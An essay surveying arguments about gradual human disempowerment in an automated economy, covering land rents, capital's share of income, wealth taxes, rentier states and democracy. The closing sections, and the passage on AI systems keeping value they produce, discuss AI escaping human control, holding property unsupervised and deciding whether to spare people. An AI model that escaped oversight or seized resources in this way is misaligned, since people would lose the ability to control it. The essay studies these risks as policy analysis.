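Even $50,000 might not be enough to live on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looked very rich. Most manufactured goods might get cheaper while AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose feeding one person takes a fifth of a hectare, and a firm could earn $1 million a year per hectare by covering the land with solar panels and computers. A farmer would have to charge $200,000 a year for that person's food to earn as much as the firm could.

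Land could become much harder to afford even if its owners' share of world income stayed small. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the share that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5%, with few signs of a rise. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the amount of land and its share of income stayed the same, rents would rise about a hundredfold. A payment of $50,000 is less than four times today's average output per person, so someone living on it could rent only about 4% as much land as a person with today's average income can now.

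Technology might solve much of this problem, since food grown in vats needs little land and solar panels can go in deserts or in space. It might also make the problem worse. Trammell and Patel expect that if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of natural resources.

A government could protect people by guaranteeing them food and housing instead of a sum of money, or by taxing the owners of resources. In the hundredfold economy, the resource owners' 5% of output would be $550 trillion, so a tax that took three-quarters of it would pay for everyone's $50,000. Trammell and Patel accept that a resource tax could provide a minimal tax base, but point out that it could do little about inequality, because it would leave the other 95% of income untouched.

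Kulveit and colleagues add that engaging virtual worlds and pleasant drugs might stay cheap even if necessities didn't. Someone could then afford any experience she liked but not a flat. Many people might turn to optimised experience because it was all they could afford, whatever they thought of Nozick's experience machine.

### Wages and the return on capital

People who own part of the economy might not need a government payment, because the income workers lose would go to the owners of machines. Trammell and Patel develop this idea from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and get better returns.

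Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing without strong redistribution. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated hammers, each extra one earned them less, while workers became more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%. If robots could do the workers' jobs, owners could keep adding robots without running short of labour, and capital's share could rise towards 100%.

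Wages might grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, according to a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. While some essential tasks still need people, cheap machines make everything around those tasks more productive, and employers compete for workers. As those tasks run out, more workers compete for fewer jobs, until nobody can earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

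Wages would therefore be a poor warning sign for workers. A plumber whose pay had doubled in five years might reasonably conclude that the pessimists were wrong and spend the money when she should have invested it in shares.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he says this would happen only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour without limit. For capital to grow without limit, each new machine must earn enough to be worth buying. If investors want a return of 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, a new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Albrecht thinks capital's share could instead settle at 60% or 80%.

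His argument about obsolescence is less convincing over the very long run, because hardware loses value quickly only while technology is improving quickly. As technology approached its limits, machines would last longer and investors could accept a lower return. But he is right that a large rise in capital's share of income need not ruin workers. If labour's share fell from 60% to 20% while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would more than triple. Trammell and Patel later clarified that by "full automation" they mean production that no longer requires labour, and said that wages might still be very high.

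Neither point guarantees that people could live on their wages. If a machine can do a day's bookkeeping for $2, an employer who cares only about cost won't pay a person more than $2 for it. The person's labour would still be worth something, but $2 a day wouldn't cover their food.

### People who own nothing

A woman whose investments now earn $2,000 a year would earn $200,000 if she kept the same share of an economy a hundred times larger, while a neighbour with no investments would still have no investment income. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%.

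The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is an especially bad investment for an automated economy, because it doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy. Much of its value comes from being near other people and their jobs. They calculate that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be worth far more once firms wanted land for solar panels.

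Poor countries would be in a similar position. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because imported machinery makes their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that this advantage would disappear if machines could run without workers. A country with little capital and no valuable minerals would then be unlikely to catch up.

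Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* summarises the argument that inequality would stop changing once human labour is not needed. Nobody could get ahead by working or starting a business, and everyone would have AI investment advice of about the same quality, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow instead, because the fastest-growing companies are often private and open only to large investors, and because some families save more than others. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back. They expect the descendants of the richest and most patient investors to eventually own almost everything.

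Human families would then compete as Bostrom's growth-minded and pleasure-loving agents do, though those that fell behind might still be extremely comfortable. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues against such a society even if it provides for everyone, because ambition would be pointless in a static world with a permanent ruling caste.

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high tax on capital, at rates that rise with wealth. They also suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps by giving every baby some capital. They consider a legal limit on how fast people may spend their capital, so that nobody permanently loses what their descendants will need. Governments could tax the rich more heavily than they do now because they would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep their earnings.

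But owners could move their capital elsewhere, and could do so much faster in a fast-growing economy. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One then raises its taxes, so she puts all her new investment in the other. She would have twice as much in the low-tax country after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but within a year if it earns 100%. A country that attracted capital this way might soon be too powerful for others to punish. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would have to be global.

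Albrecht objects that even a global tax on capital would hurt workers. If savers insist on keeping a return of 4% and governments take half of all capital income, only investments that earn at least 8% before tax would be worth making. Businesses would build fewer machines, workers would be less productive, and wages would fall. A worldwide agreement wouldn't prevent this, since savers could spend their money instead of investing it.

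This objection is strongest while most people still live on wages. Someone with neither wages nor capital could gain from the tax even if it made the economy somewhat smaller. Governments could also avoid much of the problem by taxing consumption. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel explain that in a simple automated economy, a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. The tax would give people without capital an income, but it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

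### Whether owners would stay owners

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that may be false. One that matters a great deal here is that the people who own the economy at the start will keep owning it.

Beren Millidge has defended the idea that competition can produce cooperative values, but he is much less hopeful that owning property will protect people. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he points out that in most societies before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held nearly all the capital and ran the government. Its members were well placed to own the factories too, yet within 100 or 200 years they had become minor players, even in countries that had no violent revolution. Millidge expects human owners to decline in the same way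 in an AI economy, even if they begin with all the capital.

Landowners had their wealth in farms, while the best returns came from new factories and railways. Buying a share of every established business wouldn't have helped much, because most growth came from new firms. Investors have the same difficulty today, since no fund can buy part of every start-up. Landowners also knew less than industrialists about what a factory could earn on a particular site, so they couldn't charge the full value in rent. AI systems might similarly keep some of what they produced because human investors couldn't tell how much it was worth.

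Even small losses would add up. If people lost 1% of their share of the economy to AI systems in each round of investment, they would have 37% of their original share after a hundred rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners usually capture less than half of new value. If people's share halved in each round, it would fall below 1% of its original size after seven rounds. Fast growth would make the rounds come sooner.

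People might lose most of their control over what they own before they lose ownership itself. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and usually step in only when something has gone badly wrong. AI managers could understand the business far better than shareholders and act faster than shareholders could meet.

The leak requires AI systems to hold property, or to control it through companies that nobody supervises. The industrialists who replaced the landowners were people, and the law let them keep what they earned. If the law gave everything an AI system earned to its human owner, the leak would enrich other people rather than machines. Millidge largely agrees. He proposes preventing AI systems that can support and copy themselves without human oversight, and he sees little direct economic incentive to build them. He worries more that companies will gradually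 give their systems more autonomy because it is convenient.

An individual landowner could also stay rich while the landowning class declined, for example by putting his rents into railway shares. Millidge thinks a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did centuries ago. He expects people to live better than they do now for decades or even centuries, partly because their political power should outlast their economic power and welfare states have been expanding. They might be outcompeted only in relative terms, although he leaves open whether AI systems would eventually price them out of energy or other necessities.

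*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Millidge's comparison more hopefully, to describe a peaceful transition in which people and AI systems share power. Someone who cares about the welfare of every conscious being could welcome that if the AI systems' lives were worth living. But people who had no job and owned no shares might still be unable to buy food.

### Institutions that no longer need people

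People whose labour is no longer needed would probably depend on the government for income and protection. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is less safe than it sounds, since economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people to keep them running. Nobody has seen these institutions run without people, so it is easy to credit laws and good intentions with benefits that came from this dependence.

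This dependence could end even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that left decisions to people would lose business to faster rivals, and an army that did so might lose a war. Managers and generals would therefore hand over more decisions to AI, even if they disliked the overall result.

The American economy now depends on people as both customers and workers. Consumers account for around 70% of spending, and about 60% of output goes to workers. Companies therefore have to sell things people want and offer wages they will accept. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, AI-run firms could trade mainly with one another, and fewer would make consumer goods such as shoes.

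Culture also depends on people, though less obviously, because ideas have needed living believers to spread them. A sect that persuaded all its members to stop eating would soon have nobody left. Kulveit and colleagues think this has limited how harmful an ideology can be, and that AI systems could remove the limit by spreading ideas without human believers. They give Sydney as an early, mostly harmless example of a cultural pattern that machines help to reproduce. Sydney was a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Stories about it entered the training data for later models, and users found that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

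Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that his police will refuse to shoot protesters. If taxes came from AI companies and robots did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk.

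The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil money or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens who pay no taxes are less involved in politics, and that rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kuwait and Qatar still give their citizens generous benefits, though most people living in Qatar are foreign workers without the same entitlements. A government in an automated world might likewise provide well for whichever people it chose to recognise.

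Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, so large oil revenues don't always weaken democracy. Institutions that people build while they still have power may therefore survive a great change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway's government still needs Norwegian teachers, soldiers and taxpayers. A government that could replace all of them at once would put its institutions under much greater strain.

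Government payments are the obvious remedy for lost wages, but they would shift power further towards the state. People would depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes, and it could threaten to stop paying its critics. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would reduce the danger from markets by making people rely more on the state, just as the state had less reason to serve them. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

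The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues requires people to keep losing influence without successfully resisting. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such forecasts, observes that they combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress, since people could strike, riot or vote to ban the machines while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians before that happens. The companies might succeed if people lost their jobs slowly and in small groups, but it would be harder if half a country became unemployed in two years.

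### Whether votes would be enough

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if workers lost their economic importance. They argue that political power can come from the ability to do damage as well as from being needed, and that technology may give many people this ability. With some imagination, they suggest, societies could give everyone enough destructive power to demand a say but not enough to bring down the world. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which people used to get from manual work and many now have to get from a gym.

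A commenter on the essay who appears to have helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* finds this unconvincing. Trammell and Patel's example is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus, but a virus kills people and leaves data centres running. The more a state relied on machines, the less leverage such threats would give people. If the threats did work, the state would have a reason to regard its population as dangerous, and to reduce or confine it.

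The objection is strong, because any protection that works by frightening rulers also gives them a reason to disarm the people they fear. A safer way to preserve people's power might be to leave them with authority over things a government needs, such as the authority to switch off its data centres or give orders to its robots. A government could take this authority away too, but doing so would be much harder while soldiers and officials were still human, so there is a reason to negotiate any permanent guarantees early.

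### Whether powerful AI systems would spare people

If AI systems escaped human control, people's property and votes might no longer protect them. People would then survive only if the AI systems left them alive. One hopeful argument is that sparing people would take very few resources. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI system could take almost all the rest and leave people with as much sunlight as before.

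Yudkowsky rejected this argument in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compared it to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77. That is roughly the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth's share of the Sun's light, but Arnault wouldn't give $77 to everyone who asked. Similarly, an AI system that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to spare this light just because it was a small share, since it could use the light to make slightly more paperclips.

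Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, has argued that an AI system's concern for people might be enough to save them, even if it were slight. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point, because the system would still have to want people to survive. Arnault's own giving shows the difference that caring can make. In 2019 his family and company pledged €200 million, more than a thousandth of the fortune in Yudkowsky's example, to rebuild Notre-Dame because they cared about the cathedral.

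Even very slight concern for people could be enough for an AI system to leave them their sunlight. It would do better to leave it if it valued their survival at even a billionth of everything else it could do with the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore differ mainly over how likely AI systems are to have any such concern. Training on human writing might give them some, since people care at least a little about many things, from whales to old steam engines. But a system could learn to describe kindness without being kind, and nobody can yet inspect a system's goals well enough to be sure it has any concern for people.

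A powerful AI system might also have to give up more than the sunlight people use in order to spare them. Its first factories and power stations would be on Earth, where they would compete with farms and cities. If it expanded more slowly to protect people, some distant galaxies would move out of its reach. A century's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, but that fraction is vastly more than one planet. The system might also have reason to stop people from building a rival AI, though it could do that by taking away their computers.

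People probably couldn't pay for their own protection. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky pointed out that this doesn't guarantee the weaker party enough to live on. A horse could still pull a plough after farmers had tractors, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. For the same reason, the cooperation that Millidge expects among roughly equal AI systems wouldn't necessarily include people.

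How well the survivors lived would depend on exactly what the AI system cared about. If it slightly favoured happiness in general, it might do as a utilitarian might and replace people with utilitronium, matter that would produce more happiness from the same sunlight. If it wanted only to preserve the human species, it might keep a few thousand people in a reserve. An AI system that cared about what existing people wanted for themselves would treat them far better, and doing so would take a negligible extra share of the Sun's output.
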